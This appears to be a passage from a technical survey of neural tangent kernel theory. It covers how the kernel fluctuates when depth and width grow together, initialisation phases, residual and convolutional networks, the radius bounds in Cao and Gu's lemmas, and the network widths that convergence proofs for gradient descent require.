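All of these bounds hold the depth fixed while the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both grow in ReLU networks with He initialisation, and found that the kernel then stays random however large the network is. For the kernel of a single input with itself, K(x, x), they proved that the ratio of the mean of its square to the square of its mean lies between two constants times exp(5L/m). This ratio would be 1 if K(x, x) never varied. The result holds for Gaussian weights and for other symmetric distributions with a finite fourth moment.

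Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact limit. Write r = L/m. When depth and width go to infinity together and the input dimension stays fixed, the ratio tends to

(e^{5r}/2r) · (1 − (1 − e^{−4r})/4r).

The formula can be derived from the signal calculation. The kernel is a sum over layers, and the term for layer l multiplies the forward factors of the layers before l by the backward factors of the layers after it. Each factor has variance 5/m, so each term has a ratio of about e^{5r}. The terms for two different layers share all their factors except those of the layers in between, where one term has forward factors and the other has backward factors. A forward and a backward factor of the same layer share only the random number of active neurons, which accounts for 1/m of the 5/m variance. Terms from distant layers are therefore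 less correlated, and averaging over all pairs of layers produces the bracket in the formula.

At m = 1,000 and L = 5, the ratio is 1.02, so the standard deviation of K(x, x) across random draws is about 14% of its mean. At L = 100 the ratio is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 67% of the mean. At L = m the ratio is 56, and the standard deviation is more than seven times the mean. Seleznova and Kutyniok compared their formulas with 500 random networks for each of many configurations at widths of 100, 200 and 500, and found close agreement once the networks were reasonably deep and wide.

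For networks with layers of unequal width, Hanin and Nica replace L/m by the sum of 1/width over the layers. Narrow layers dominate this sum, so a single layer of 10 neurons adds as much randomness as 100 layers of 1,000. The sum stays small at any depth if later layers are wide enough. For example, it stays below 1.65/m if layer k has k²m neurons. Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, proved that the kernel concentrates around its limit for widths that grow in this way, with an error of order L/√m up to logarithms.

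They also found that the absolute value is a better activation function than ReLU in this respect. The calculation for one layer suggests this is because the absolute value switches no neurons off and reduces the variance per layer from 5/m to 2/m.

Randomness at the start would not by itself rule out the kernel regime, because a network can train with a random kernel that stays constant. Hanin and Nica therefore also calculated how far the first step of SGD moves K(x, x), for the squared loss and a single training example. Relative to the mean of K(x, x), the average change is of order

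(L²/(m·d)) · exp(5L/m)

times the step size, where d is the input dimension. At fixed depth it shrinks like 1/m, in line with the theory of Jacot and colleagues. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, it does not shrink. The size of the effect depends strongly on the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, the expression is about 0.005 at L = 100 and m = 1,000, against a spread of 67% in the starting kernel.

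Hanin and Nica conjecture that networks with small but positive L/m are stable enough to train and flexible enough to adapt their kernel to the data, which they call weak feature learning. Their evidence is the size of one average step, which does not establish that the kernel change is useful. They add that gradient-based training of fully connected ReLU networks becomes numerically unstable unless L/m is fairly small.

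### Ordered, critical and chaotic initialisation

If the hidden weights have variance σ²/m, each ReLU layer multiplies the expected squared length of the signal by a = σ²/2. He initialisation sets σ² = 2, so a is 1 and the expected squared length stays constant. With σ² = 1.8, a is 0.9, and about 0.00003 of the expected squared length remains after 100 layers. With σ² = 2.2, a is 1.1, and it grows about 14,000-fold over the same depth. Gradients shrink or grow in the same way. Values of σ² below 2 are called the ordered phase, values above 2 the chaotic phase, and 2 itself the critical point, or edge of chaos. Other activation functions have the same phases with different boundaries.

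Seleznova and Kutyniok worked out the fluctuations of the kernel in all three phases. In the chaotic phase, the ratio follows the formula above for any input dimension. At the critical point, it also grows exponentially with L/m, but more slowly if the input dimension grows with the width. In the ordered phase, it tends to 1, so the kernel becomes deterministic even when depth and width grow together. They also showed that the relative change in the kernel after one gradient step on one example is infinite in the chaotic limit and zero in the ordered limit. They conclude that the kernel regime can describe networks with a substantial depth-to-width ratio only in the ordered phase.

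The drawback of that stability is that the kernel carries little information about the inputs. These networks have trainable biases that start at zero, so the kernel contains the gradients of the biases as well as those of the weights. For a = 0.9, L = 100, an input of length 1 and hidden layers as wide as the input, the bias gradients contribute about 10 to K(x, x) on average, and the weight gradients about 0.003. Nearly all of the kernel comes from the biases of the last few layers, and the kernel has almost the same value for every pair of inputs.

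Cao and Gu's network has no biases, so the ordered phase would not help. Multiplying every weight matrix of such a ReLU network by a constant also multiplies its output and gradients by constants. The kernel therefore changes by a fixed factor, and its relative spread between random draws is the same in every phase.

The one-step theorem also gives little information about full training. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained ReLU networks of depth 20 and width 300 on MNIST with σ² equal to 1, 2 and 2.2, using Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They tracked the kernel values for 100 images, ten of each digit. At the start, the values did not depend on whether two images showed the same digit. During training, they became larger for pairs with the same digit, most quickly in the early stages. The kernel also changed considerably in the ordered network.

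### Very deep networks of infinite width

Taking the width to infinity first removes the randomness, but a different problem appears as the depth increases. The layer-by-layer formulas for the limiting kernel contain the angle θₗ between the signals of two inputs. Once this angle is small, each layer reduces it by about θₗ²/(3π). After many layers the angle is therefore close to 3π/l, whatever it was at the start. The factor (π − θₗ)/π in the update of Tₗ is then about 1 − 3/l, so that

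Tₗ₊₁ ≈ Tₗ(1 − 3/l) + 1,

and the solution for large l is Tₗ ≈ l/4. For an input paired with itself, Tₗ = l. In a very deep network the kernel value of any two different inputs is thus a quarter of the value of an input with itself. The table shows how slowly this happens, using Cao and Gu's kernel for inputs at two different angles.

| Angle between the inputs | L = 2 | L = 30 | L = 300 | Infinite depth |
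|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 60 degrees | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The kernel values for a near neighbour and a distant input differ clearly at depth 2 but hardly at all at depth 300. In the infinite-depth limit, kernel regression still fits every training label, but it predicts the same value, (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 3), at every new input. This value is close to the average label.

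Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* that the kernel becomes trivial in this sense for fully connected networks and, under an extra assumption on the inputs, for convolutional ones. At the critical point, the kernel divided by depth L approaches its limit at the slow rate log(L)/L. In the ordered and chaotic phases, the kernel approaches a constant exponentially fast, and this constant is the same for all pairs of inputs.

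Their experiments on MNIST compared ordinary SGD with training of the linearised network, and counted training as successful if test accuracy was clearly above the 10% expected from guessing. At depth 3, both methods succeeded with every initialisation. At depth 30, both succeeded at the critical point and failed elsewhere. At depth 300, SGD still succeeded at the critical point, but the linearised network failed with every initialisation. This is strong evidence that the kernel does not explain how very deep fully connected networks learn.

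St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, disputes, for overparameterised networks in general, the view that the deep limit is always trivial. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, prove a more specific exception for bounded, smooth activation functions such as tanh and sine. At a single choice of weight and bias variances, the similarity of two signals at infinite depth still depends on the similarity of the inputs, and the kernel becomes exactly proportional to it. They also show that orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths exactly before the activation function, remove the leading fluctuations of order L/m that independent Gaussian weights cause. Their assumptions exclude ReLU.

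### Residual networks and other architectures

In fully connected networks, then, the kernel depends on whether the width goes to infinity before the depth or together with it. This need not matter in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, proved that the limit at initialisation is the same whichever of the two goes to infinity first, provided the corrections are small enough to keep the output from blowing up. This is usually done by multiplying each correction by 1/√L, where L is the depth.

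A rough version of the signal calculation explains the difference. In a fully connected network, the variances of the layers add up to 5L/m. In a residual layer, the random part of the change is scaled by 1/√L, so its variance is of order 1/(L·m). Over L layers this adds up to order 1/m, regardless of depth.

The first proofs concerned the covariance of the signals, a simpler object than the kernel. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends them to more general scaling factors, with errors that shrink like 1/√m in the width m and 1/L in the depth L, but leaves open what happens in training. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, have since proved that the limits also commute after any fixed number of gradient steps, for networks without a non-linear activation function. Their proof needs gradient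 clipping, which caps the size of each step. Without clipping, only a weaker kind of convergence holds. Their scaling of the weights and step sizes keeps the hidden layers changing during training even at infinite width, so the theorem does not cover the kernel regime.

The effect of depth also depends on how the weights are initialised and whether layers share them. *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks* (2022) describes a special initialisation under which a narrow network's suitably scaled kernel becomes deterministic as depth alone goes to infinity, and stays constant during training. By contrast, in linear recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every step, finite-width effects already matter when the depth is of order √m.

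### Measurements in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image, and their layer width is the number of channels, C, rather than the number of neurons. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, tested whether L/C, where L is the number of convolutional layers, plays the same role as L/m in fully connected networks. They used tanh networks with 2 to 32 convolutional layers and 16 to 256 channels, initialised in the ordered phase (σ² = 1), at the critical point (σ² = 3.44) and in the chaotic phase (σ² = 5).

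To measure how much the kernel varies between random initialisations, they drew 1,000 random networks per configuration and computed K(x, x) for 16 images. The spread grew with L/C at the critical point and in the chaotic phase, and stayed small in the ordered phase, as in fully connected networks. At the critical point, the curves for different numbers of channels nearly coincided once the networks were large enough, which suggests that L/C alone determines the spread there. In the chaotic phase the curves stayed apart, whereas those of fully connected networks coincided.

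They then trained the networks to tell airplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. They used full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss and stopped when the mean squared error reached 0.1 or after 100,000 steps. To measure the change in the kernel, they flattened the kernel matrix of 256 images into a vector and computed 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors before and after training. This rotation is zero if training only rescales the kernel.

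The rotation generally increased with L/C, including in the ordered phase, where at 256 channels it grew about tenfold with depth while the kernel's spread between random draws at initialisation hardly changed. A kernel that barely varies between random draws can therefore still change a lot in training. Part of the rotation may come from slow training, because deep networks in the ordered phase need many steps, and the deepest ones did not train at all. The measurements cover only three training runs per configuration, one image task and one family of networks, so they do not show how much of the rotation slow training caused. Matveev and colleagues call the study preliminary.

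They repeated the experiment with fully connected networks of width 9C, so that each neuron had as many incoming connections as in a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters. At the critical point and in the chaotic phase, the kernel of these networks stayed nearly constant during training when the depth-to-width ratio was small, as the theory predicts. At the same small ratios, the convolutional kernels rotated more, though still only slightly. Their overall size changed by an amount comparable to the starting kernel, so a low depth-to-width ratio did not put these convolutional networks in the kernel regime.

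## How far the weights can move before the linear approximation fails

The bounds in the previous section hold at the random initialisation. After one training step, the weights depend on the data and are no longer independent Gaussian draws, so the calculations behind those bounds no longer apply. Cao and Gu prove lemmas that hold for every weight setting close to the initialisation, which extends the bounds to the whole of training as long as the weights stay close.

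"Close" means that each weight matrix lies within a radius ω of its starting value in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The natural radius is R/√m, where m is the width and R does not depend on it. The gradient of the output with respect to one layer has norm about √m, so moving the layer by R/√m along the gradient changes the output by about R, which is enough to fit labels of ±1. A starting matrix has a Frobenius norm of about √(2m), so at m = 1,000 and R = 1 a layer changes by at most 0.07% of its norm.

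If no ReLU unit switches between active and inactive, the output is a product of matrices, and the linear approximation's error comes only from products of two or more small weight changes. Units that switch cause a larger error, so the proofs begin by counting them.

### How many units can switch

When a signal of length 1 enters a hidden layer of width m, the weighted sum gⱼ in unit j is Gaussian at initialisation with variance 2/m, so its typical size is 1.4/√m. If the layer's weights move by at most ω, the sums shift by amounts δⱼ whose squares add up to at most ω². Unit j can switch on or off only if |δⱼ| is at least |gⱼ|.

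Now choose a threshold s and treat the units on either side of it separately. About m · s√(m/π) units start within s of zero, and any of them might switch. A unit that starts further away has to move by more than s, which uses up more than s² of the total ω², so at most ω²/s² of these units can switch. The number of switching units is therefore at most about

s · m^(3/2)/√π + ω²/s².

Raising the threshold s increases the first term and decreases the second. Their sum is smallest at s ≈ 1.5 · ω^(2/3)/√m, where it is about 1.3 · mω^(2/3).

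This estimate is nearly exact for the worst case. The smallest weight change that switches a given number of units pushes the pre-activations closest to zero across it, and a total squared change of ω² can switch about 0.98 · mω^(2/3) units this way. With ω = 1/√m, that is 98 units out of 1,000, or 9,800 out of a million. The number of switching units grows like m^(2/3), while their share of the layer shrinks like m^(−1/3).

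The bound can cover all weight settings in the ball at once because the starting weights alone determine which units lie near zero. The number of these units is a count of independent events, so the probability that it exceeds twice its mean μ is at most exp(−μ/3). Here μ is of order mω^(2/3), which gives the exponential in the failure probabilities below.

In a deep network a unit's input also shifts because earlier layers have changed. Each layer's weight change moves the signal by at most about ω, and the later layers stretch that movement by at most a constant times √L. Adding up to L such contributions gives a shift of order ωL^(3/2). Putting this in place of ω turns the count into

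m · (ωL^(3/2))^(2/3) = mω^(2/3)L,

which is the bound in Lemma D.1.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who proved the underlying result, also handle a second part of the shift. Its total length may be as large as ωL^(5/2)√log m, but it is spread so evenly that no single unit receives more than this amount divided by √m. It therefore switches only a fraction of order ωL^(5/2)√log m of the units. This fraction stays below ω^(2/3)L if ω is at most of order L^(−9/2)(log m)^(−3/2), which is the radius limit in Lemma D.1.

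### Signal lengths, matrix products and gradients

Lemma B.1 shows that, for every weight setting in the ball, every hidden signal of every training example has a length between 1/2 and 3/2. The starting lengths lie between 3/4 and 5/4, and the signals shift by an amount of order ωL^(5/2)√log m, so the result follows once the shift is below 1/4. This step alone would allow ω up to order L^(−5/2)(log m)^(−1/2). The stated limit, L^(−9/2)(log m)^(−3), is much stricter because the bound on the shift, which depends on the number of units that switch, requires it.

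Gradients travel backwards through products of weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between them that marks the active units. Lemma B.2 bounds these products, even if someone alters up to order mω^(2/3)L of the marks in each layer. It has three parts:

- A product over any run of hidden layers stretches a vector by at most order √L.
- If the product also includes the last row of weights, it is the backward vector from the previous section, and its length stays at most of order 1.
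- The backward vectors of any two weight settings in the ball differ by at most order ω^(1/3)L²√log m.

The last bound determines how accurate the linear approximation is, and a short calculation reproduces that bound. If we change the marks one layer at a time, at most s = mω^(2/3)L units differ at each layer. The backward vector has length of order 1, and its m entries behave roughly like Gaussian draws, so any s of them have a combined length of at most about √(s log m/m) = ω^(1/3)√(L log m). The remaining layers stretch this by at most √L, so each layer contributes at most about ω^(1/3)L√log m. Summing over the L layers gives ω^(1/3)L²√log m.

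This also explains the L^(−6) in the later conditions. The backward vector can stay of order 1 only if its change is at most of order 1, and ω^(1/3)L²√log m ≤ 1 means ω ≤ L^(−6)(log m)^(−3/2).

By Lemma B.3, the gradient of the output with respect to any layer has Frobenius norm at most order √m throughout the ball. As at the random start, this norm is √m times the product of the lengths of the incoming signal and the backward vector. Lemma B.1 bounds the length of the signal and Lemma B.2 that of the backward vector, which gives the result. The same bound holds for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on any example, because the loss changes by at most as much as the output does. One SGD step of size η therefore moves each layer by at most order η√m, and the training proofs use this to keep the weights inside the ball.

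### Near-linearity of the network

Lemma 4.1 compares the network at one weight setting W′ with its linear approximation around another setting W. Both can be anywhere in the ball, so neither has to be the random start. For every training input,

|f(W′) − f(W) − ∇f(W) · (W′ − W)| ≤ O(ω^(1/3)L²√(m log m)) · (‖W′₁ − W₁‖ + … + ‖W′_{L−1} − W_{L−1}‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, which never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

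The proof uses the fact that, for any two numbers a and b, the ReLU function σ satisfies σ(a) − σ(b) = c(a − b) for some c between 0 and 1. Here c is 1 if both numbers are positive, 0 if both are negative, and can lie in between only if their signs differ. Applying this layer by layer expresses the change in the last hidden signal exactly as a sum over layers. Each term multiplies the incoming signal by the change in that layer's weights and then by a product of later matrices. The linear approximation has the same form with a slightly different backward vector. Lemma B.2 bounds the difference between these vectors, Lemma B.1 bounds the signal, and the factor √m comes from the definition of the network. The last layer does not appear in the sum because the output is exactly linear in its weights.

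At the radius ω = R/√m, each term in the sum is at most of order R/√m, and the total error is at most of order

R^(4/3) · L³ · √log m · m^(−1/6).

Apart from the logarithm, halving this bound takes 64 times the width, and reducing it tenfold takes a million times the width.

The lemma also requires ω to be at most a constant times L^(−6)(log m)^(−3/2). With every unstated constant set to 1, R = 1 and L = 5, this condition alone requires a width of about 6 × 10¹², at which a single weight matrix would have about 4 × 10²⁵ entries. Even at that width, the bound on the error is about 5, while the untrained network's outputs are of order 1. A bound below 0.1 requires a width of about 6 × 10²³. The true constants could make the required widths much larger or smaller, but given the exponents, only very small constants would bring them near the widths of real networks.

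### Near-convexity of the loss

The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the output, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Since the output is almost linear in the weights, the loss on each example should be almost convex in them. Lemma 4.2 makes this precise. For any ε > 0 and a small enough ω, every pair of weight settings in the ball satisfies

Lᵢ(W′) ≥ Lᵢ(W) + ∇Lᵢ(W) · (W′ − W) − ε,

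where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. Without the ε, this is the definition of convexity, which is that the function lies above each of its tangent planes. The error is at most the linearisation error, because the loss changes no faster than the output. If W is the current setting and W′ a better one, the inequality shows that the gradient step points towards W′ up to an error of ε, and this is what standard proofs about convex optimisation need.

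The printed limit on the radius is of order

L^(−6) · m^(−3/8) · (log m)^(−3/2) · ε^(3/4).

Unlike the earlier limits, this one shrinks as the width grows. A ball of radius R/√m shrinks only slightly faster, so the ratio of the limit to the ball's radius grows like m^(1/8). For the ball to fit within the limit, the width must therefore exceed the eighth power of the other factors combined, which turns the L^(−6) in the limit into a factor of L⁴⁸ in the required width. With constants of 1, L = 5, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required width is about 5 × 10⁶⁵.

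That number is so large mostly because of how the lemma combines its conditions. The proof requires ω to be within the limit of Lemma 4.1 and at most of order L^(−9/4) · m^(−3/8) · (log m)^(−3/8) · ε^(3/4), which keeps the linearisation error below ε. The lemma uses a single limit that implies both. Imposing the two conditions separately replaces L⁴⁸ by L¹⁸ and lowers the width to about 6 × 10²³, which, as expected, is the same width as for a linearisation error of 0.1.

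### The conditions side by side

Each lemma fails with probability at most a prefactor times exp(−Ω(mω^(2/3)L)). The prefactor is of order nL when the proof sums over examples and layers, and of order nL² when it sums over examples and pairs of layers.

| Lemma | What holds for all weights in the ball | Largest ω, up to a constant | Prefactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.1 | At most order mω^(2/3)L units per layer switch | L^(−9/2)(log m)^(−3/2) | nL |
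| B.1 | Hidden signals have lengths between 1/2 and 3/2 | L^(−9/2)(log m)^(−3) | nL |
| B.2 | Matrix products stay bounded and change little | L^(−6)(log m)^(−3) | nL² |
| B.3 | Each layer's gradient has norm at most order √m | L^(−6)(log m)^(−3) | nL² |
| 4.1 | The network is nearly linear in its weights | L^(−6)(log m)^(−3/2) | nL² |
| 4.2 | The loss is convex up to an error ε | L^(−6)m^(−3/8)(log m)^(−3/2)ε^(3/4) | nL² |

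Cao and Gu state Lemma 4.1 with a power of −3/2 on log m in the radius, but derive it from Lemmas B.1 and B.2, which both require −3. Their proof therefore establishes Lemma 4.1 only for the smaller radius. With constants of 1 and L = 5, the power −3 raises the width at which a ball of radius 1/√m fits from 6 × 10¹² to about 1.3 × 10¹⁸. The calculation for the backward vector suggests that −3/2 is the natural power and that −3 is an inherited safety margin. A new proof that uses these lemmas can avoid the question by using −3 throughout, which loses only logarithmic factors.

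### The window for the radius

The table gives only upper limits on ω, but the failure probability also sets a lower limit. If mω^(2/3)L is small, the exponential is close to 1 and the prefactor pushes the bound on the failure probability above 1, so the statement guarantees nothing. For L = 5, n = 50,000 examples and a failure rate of 1%, with constants of 1, mω^(2/3)L has to be at least 18.6, so ω ≥ (3.7/m)^(3/2).

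The lower limit on ω is needed because the bound on the number of switching units falls below one when ω is tiny, yet some unit may by chance start so close to zero that even a tiny weight change switches it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state this limit explicitly in their theorems, while Cao and Gu leave it implicit in the probability.

The lower limit on ω in Lemmas B.1 and B.3 is an artefact of how they are stated. Their conclusions do not become sharper as ω shrinks, so a bound that holds on a large ball also holds on every smaller ball inside it. For a very small radius, one can therefore apply these lemmas at the largest allowed ω, where the failure probability is much lower. This does not work for Lemma D.1 or Lemma 4.1, whose bounds depend on ω.

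The table below shows the window for Lemma 4.1 at two widths, for the same L, n and failure rate.

| Width m | Smallest useful ω | Largest allowed ω | 1/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The lower and upper limits on the radius first allow a range of values at a width of about 23,000, but those radii are far too small for training. At m = 10⁵, a radius of 1/√m is about 2,000 times the upper limit. The upper limit depends on the width only through its logarithm, so 1/√m falls faster and reaches the limit at a width of about 6 × 10¹². The lower limit falls like m^(−3/2), much faster than 1/√m, so in practice only the upper limit determines how wide the network has to be.

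### Why the error shrinks so slowly

The rate m^(−1/6) comes from the kink in ReLU. The simplest case shows how. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single input, and move only the first layer's weights. A unit that does not switch causes no linearisation error at all. For a unit that switches, the approximation is wrong by at most its shift |δⱼ|, times an output weight that is of order 1 after multiplication by √m. About mω^(2/3) units can switch, and their shifts have a combined length of at most ω. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the shifts add up to at most

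√(mω^(2/3)) · ω = √m · ω^(4/3),

which is R^(4/3) · m^(−1/6) at ω = R/√m.

A better proof cannot improve this rate as long as the lemma covers the whole ball, because someone who knows the starting weights can pick the units near zero whose output weights are positive and push them across zero. The shifts that maximise the error make it about 0.46 · R^(4/3) · m^(−1/6), so the exponent is exact for this network.

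A single gradient step on the same input moves every active unit in proportion to its output weight, regardless of how close the unit is to zero, so its linearisation error is much smaller than that of the worst step of the same length. For a step of total length R/√m, the output changes by about 0.71R and the linearisation error is about 0.23R²/√m. At a million neurons and R = 1, the error is 0.0002, against 0.046 for the worst step. The gradient step switches about 160 units, compared with almost 10,000 in the worst case.

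Training on many examples for many steps moves the weights in a more complicated way than one step on one example. But the comparison suggests that the rate in Lemma 4.1 is only m^(−1/6) because the lemma also covers weight settings that training would not normally reach. To prove the faster rate for ReLU, one would have to show that gradient descent does not disproportionately affect units near zero, which requires tracking the weights during training instead of proving a bound for all nearby weights.

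Smooth activation functions avoid the problem even in the worst case. In the small smooth network of Plenk and colleagues, training moves the weights by a total distance of order R. If unit j has output weight aⱼ and its input weight moves by δⱼ, the unit's linearisation error is at most a constant times |aⱼ|δⱼ²/√m. The δⱼ² sum to at most order R², so the total error is of order R²/√m, apart from a logarithmic factor for the largest output weight. Halving this error takes four times the width instead of 64 times. Lee and colleagues' theorem for deep smooth networks gives the same rate.

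A deep ReLU network would keep the 1/√m rate if the on–off states of all its units stayed fixed. The remaining error would come from products of weight changes in two different layers, which are of order ω², and multiplying by √m gives R²/√m. The whole gap between 1/√m and m^(−1/6) is therefore due to units switching on or off.

### What Cao and Gu took over and what they added

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved the hardest steps: the bounds on the number of switching units and on matrix products, and the exact formula for the difference between two hidden signals. Cao and Gu credit them for all of these, but mostly use the numbering of an older version of the paper. In the current version, Lemma 5.2 is Lemma 8.2, Lemmas 5.6 and 5.7 are Lemmas 8.6 and 8.7, and Claim 8.2 is Claim 11.2.

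Cao and Gu train every layer, whereas Allen-Zhu and colleagues keep the first and last weight matrices fixed. For the last layer, Cao and Gu add two terms of order √L · ω to the bound on the backward vector, which are smaller than the existing term. For the first layer, they only remark that training it does not affect the result. This is plausible, because a change of size ω in the first matrix shifts the first hidden signal by at most ω, as in any other layer.

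Cao and Gu (2019) prove near-linearity between any two points in the ball around the random initialisation. They compare the backward vector at each point with the one at initialisation and add the two differences. Covering any two points matters for SGD, because the relevant tangent plane is the one at the current weights. They also add near-convexity of the loss, through which the sign-change argument enters their generalisation bound.

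Their paper on full gradient descent, *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-Parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, has its own versions of the lemmas. There the output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, and the radius is τ. In terms of the number of hidden layers, H = L − 1, its Lemmas 5.1 and 5.2 require

m ≥ C · max{H² log(mn/δ), H^(−8/3) τ^(−4/3) log(m/(τδ))} and τ ≤ c · H^(−6)(log m)^(−3/2),

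and they then hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Stating the condition on m directly spares the reader from working it out from an exponential. It also makes the lower end of the window visible. The second term in the maximum means that τ has to be at least of order H^(−2)m^(−3/4), up to logarithms. This is higher than the m^(−3/2) implicit in the SGD paper, but still below R/√m for wide networks.

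Lemma 5.2 has the same near-linearity bound as Lemma 4.1, with the factor L²τ^(1/3)√(m log m), and both radius conditions contain log m to the power −3/2. With H = 4 and constants of 1, a ball of radius 1/√m meets the condition at a width of about 3 × 10¹¹, a twentieth of the SGD paper's figure for the same network. The figures differ only because L has different meanings in the two papers.

The two papers differ more in what they conclude about the loss. Lemma 5.1 bounds the gradient of the average loss by order √m times the average probability that the network gives to the wrong label, so the gradient shrinks as the network learns. The bound in Lemma B.3 is of order √m, without the probability factor. The second half of Lemma 5.2 bounds the loss after a move from above by the linear prediction plus two error terms, one proportional to the size of the move times that same average probability,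 and the other proportional to the square of that size. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call such a bound semi-smoothness. It guarantees that a small gradient step lowers the training loss, provided the gradient is large enough. Lemma 4.2 gives a lower bound on the loss, which compares the current weights with any better setting in the ball and does not require the loss to fall at every step.

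## Proofs that gradient descent fits the data, and the widths they need

The lemmas for the ball around the starting weights apply to training only if the weights stay in that ball. If the training error falls quickly, they stay there because the gradients soon become small and the weights stop moving. But the proof that the error falls quickly assumes that the weights are still close to the start. The convergence proofs of 2018 and 2019 resolve this circularity with the same argument, which works only if the network is wide enough.

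### The argument for one hidden layer

The simplest version comes from Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√m) · (a₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ · x)).

Gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors trains the weight vectors w, which start as standard Gaussian draws. The output weights a are fixed at random values of +1 or −1. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1, so the kernel value for two inputs is their inner product times the share of units that are active on both. This value changes only when units switch on or off.

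At initialisation, each entry of the kernel matrix lies within about 1/√m of its infinite-width limit. If m is at least of order (n²/λ₀²) · log(n/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix is at least ¾λ₀.

Because the list of training errors e obeys de/dt = −Ke, its squared length changes at the rate −2e · Ke. While the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ₀/2, this rate is at most −λ₀‖e‖², and so

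‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t) · ‖e(0)‖².

Fast decay limits the movement of the weights. Each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) · ‖e‖. Adding this up over unlimited time gives a total distance of at most

D = 2√n · ‖e(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

The paper prints this without the factor 2, which does not affect the order of the result.

Small movement in turn keeps the kernel stable. A unit whose weights move by at most D can switch on a given input only if its weighted sum started within D of zero. A standard Gaussian number falls in that range with probability at most 0.8D, so at most about that fraction of the units can switch on each input. Each kernel value therefore changes by at most about 1.6D, and the whole matrix by at most n times that. The smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 if the matrix changes by less than λ₀/4, which holds when D is below a threshold R of order λ₀/n.

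A proof by contradiction removes the apparent circularity in these steps, each of which relies on the one before it having held so far. If some weight vector eventually travelled the distance R, there would be a first time this happened. Until then the kernel would be stable, so the error would decay and no weight vector would move further than D. If D is smaller than R, this is a contradiction, so no weight vector ever travels the distance R.

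The threshold R does not depend on the width m, while D shrinks like 1/√m, so D falls below R once the network is wide enough. With ‖e(0)‖² of order n, the counting above requires m to be of order n⁴/λ₀⁴. Du, Zhai and colleagues state the larger condition n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) because they chose the simplest probability bounds. They bound the change in the matrix by summing the changes in all n² entries, and they use Markov's inequality, which introduces a factor of 1/δ where sharper inequalities give only log(1/δ).

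In the earlier kernel example, the two training inputs are 60 degrees apart. The hidden weights contribute a kernel matrix with rows (0.5, 0.167) and (0.167, 0.5), so λ₀ is 1/3. With a failure rate of 1% for each probability bound and the constants worked out, the printed argument requires about 1.3 trillion neurons, and the sharper counting requires about 1.3 million. Controlling the kernel at initialisation takes only about 2,000, so nearly all of the width is needed to keep the kernel stable during training.

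The argument is easier for this network than for deep networks because every unit's weights have the same limit on how fast they can move. Training therefore cannot concentrate its movement on the units near zero, as happens in the worst case of the near-linearity lemma. As a result, the share of units that switch shrinks like m^(−1/2) instead of m^(−1/3).

Du, Zhai and colleagues extend the result to gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n², where each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. Training both layers under gradient flow increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor. The theorem holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, which gives a first explanation of why networks can memorise random labels. In an experiment with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units switched on or off, and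 their weights moved less from initialisation. These results agree with the argument but do not test how much width is necessary.

### Deep networks

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the same argument to deep networks. They use smooth activation functions such as log(1 + eᶻ) and train every layer. The kernel matrix is a sum of one matrix per layer, and none of these has a negative eigenvalue, so it is enough to show that one of them has only positive eigenvalues. They use the matrix of the last hidden layer, whose smallest limiting eigenvalue is λ in the table below.

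In the analysis by Du, Lee and colleagues, an error in the first layer's matrix can grow by a constant factor in every later layer, so the required width includes a factor exponential in depth. In a residual network with corrections scaled by 1/H, where H = L − 1 is the number of hidden layers, the error grows only by (1 + O(1/H))^H, which stays bounded. They present this as an advantage of residual networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues object that this advantage does not exist for ReLU, since the width they require is polynomial in depth for both kinds of network. They also point out that λ depends on n and depth in a way that is hard to work out.

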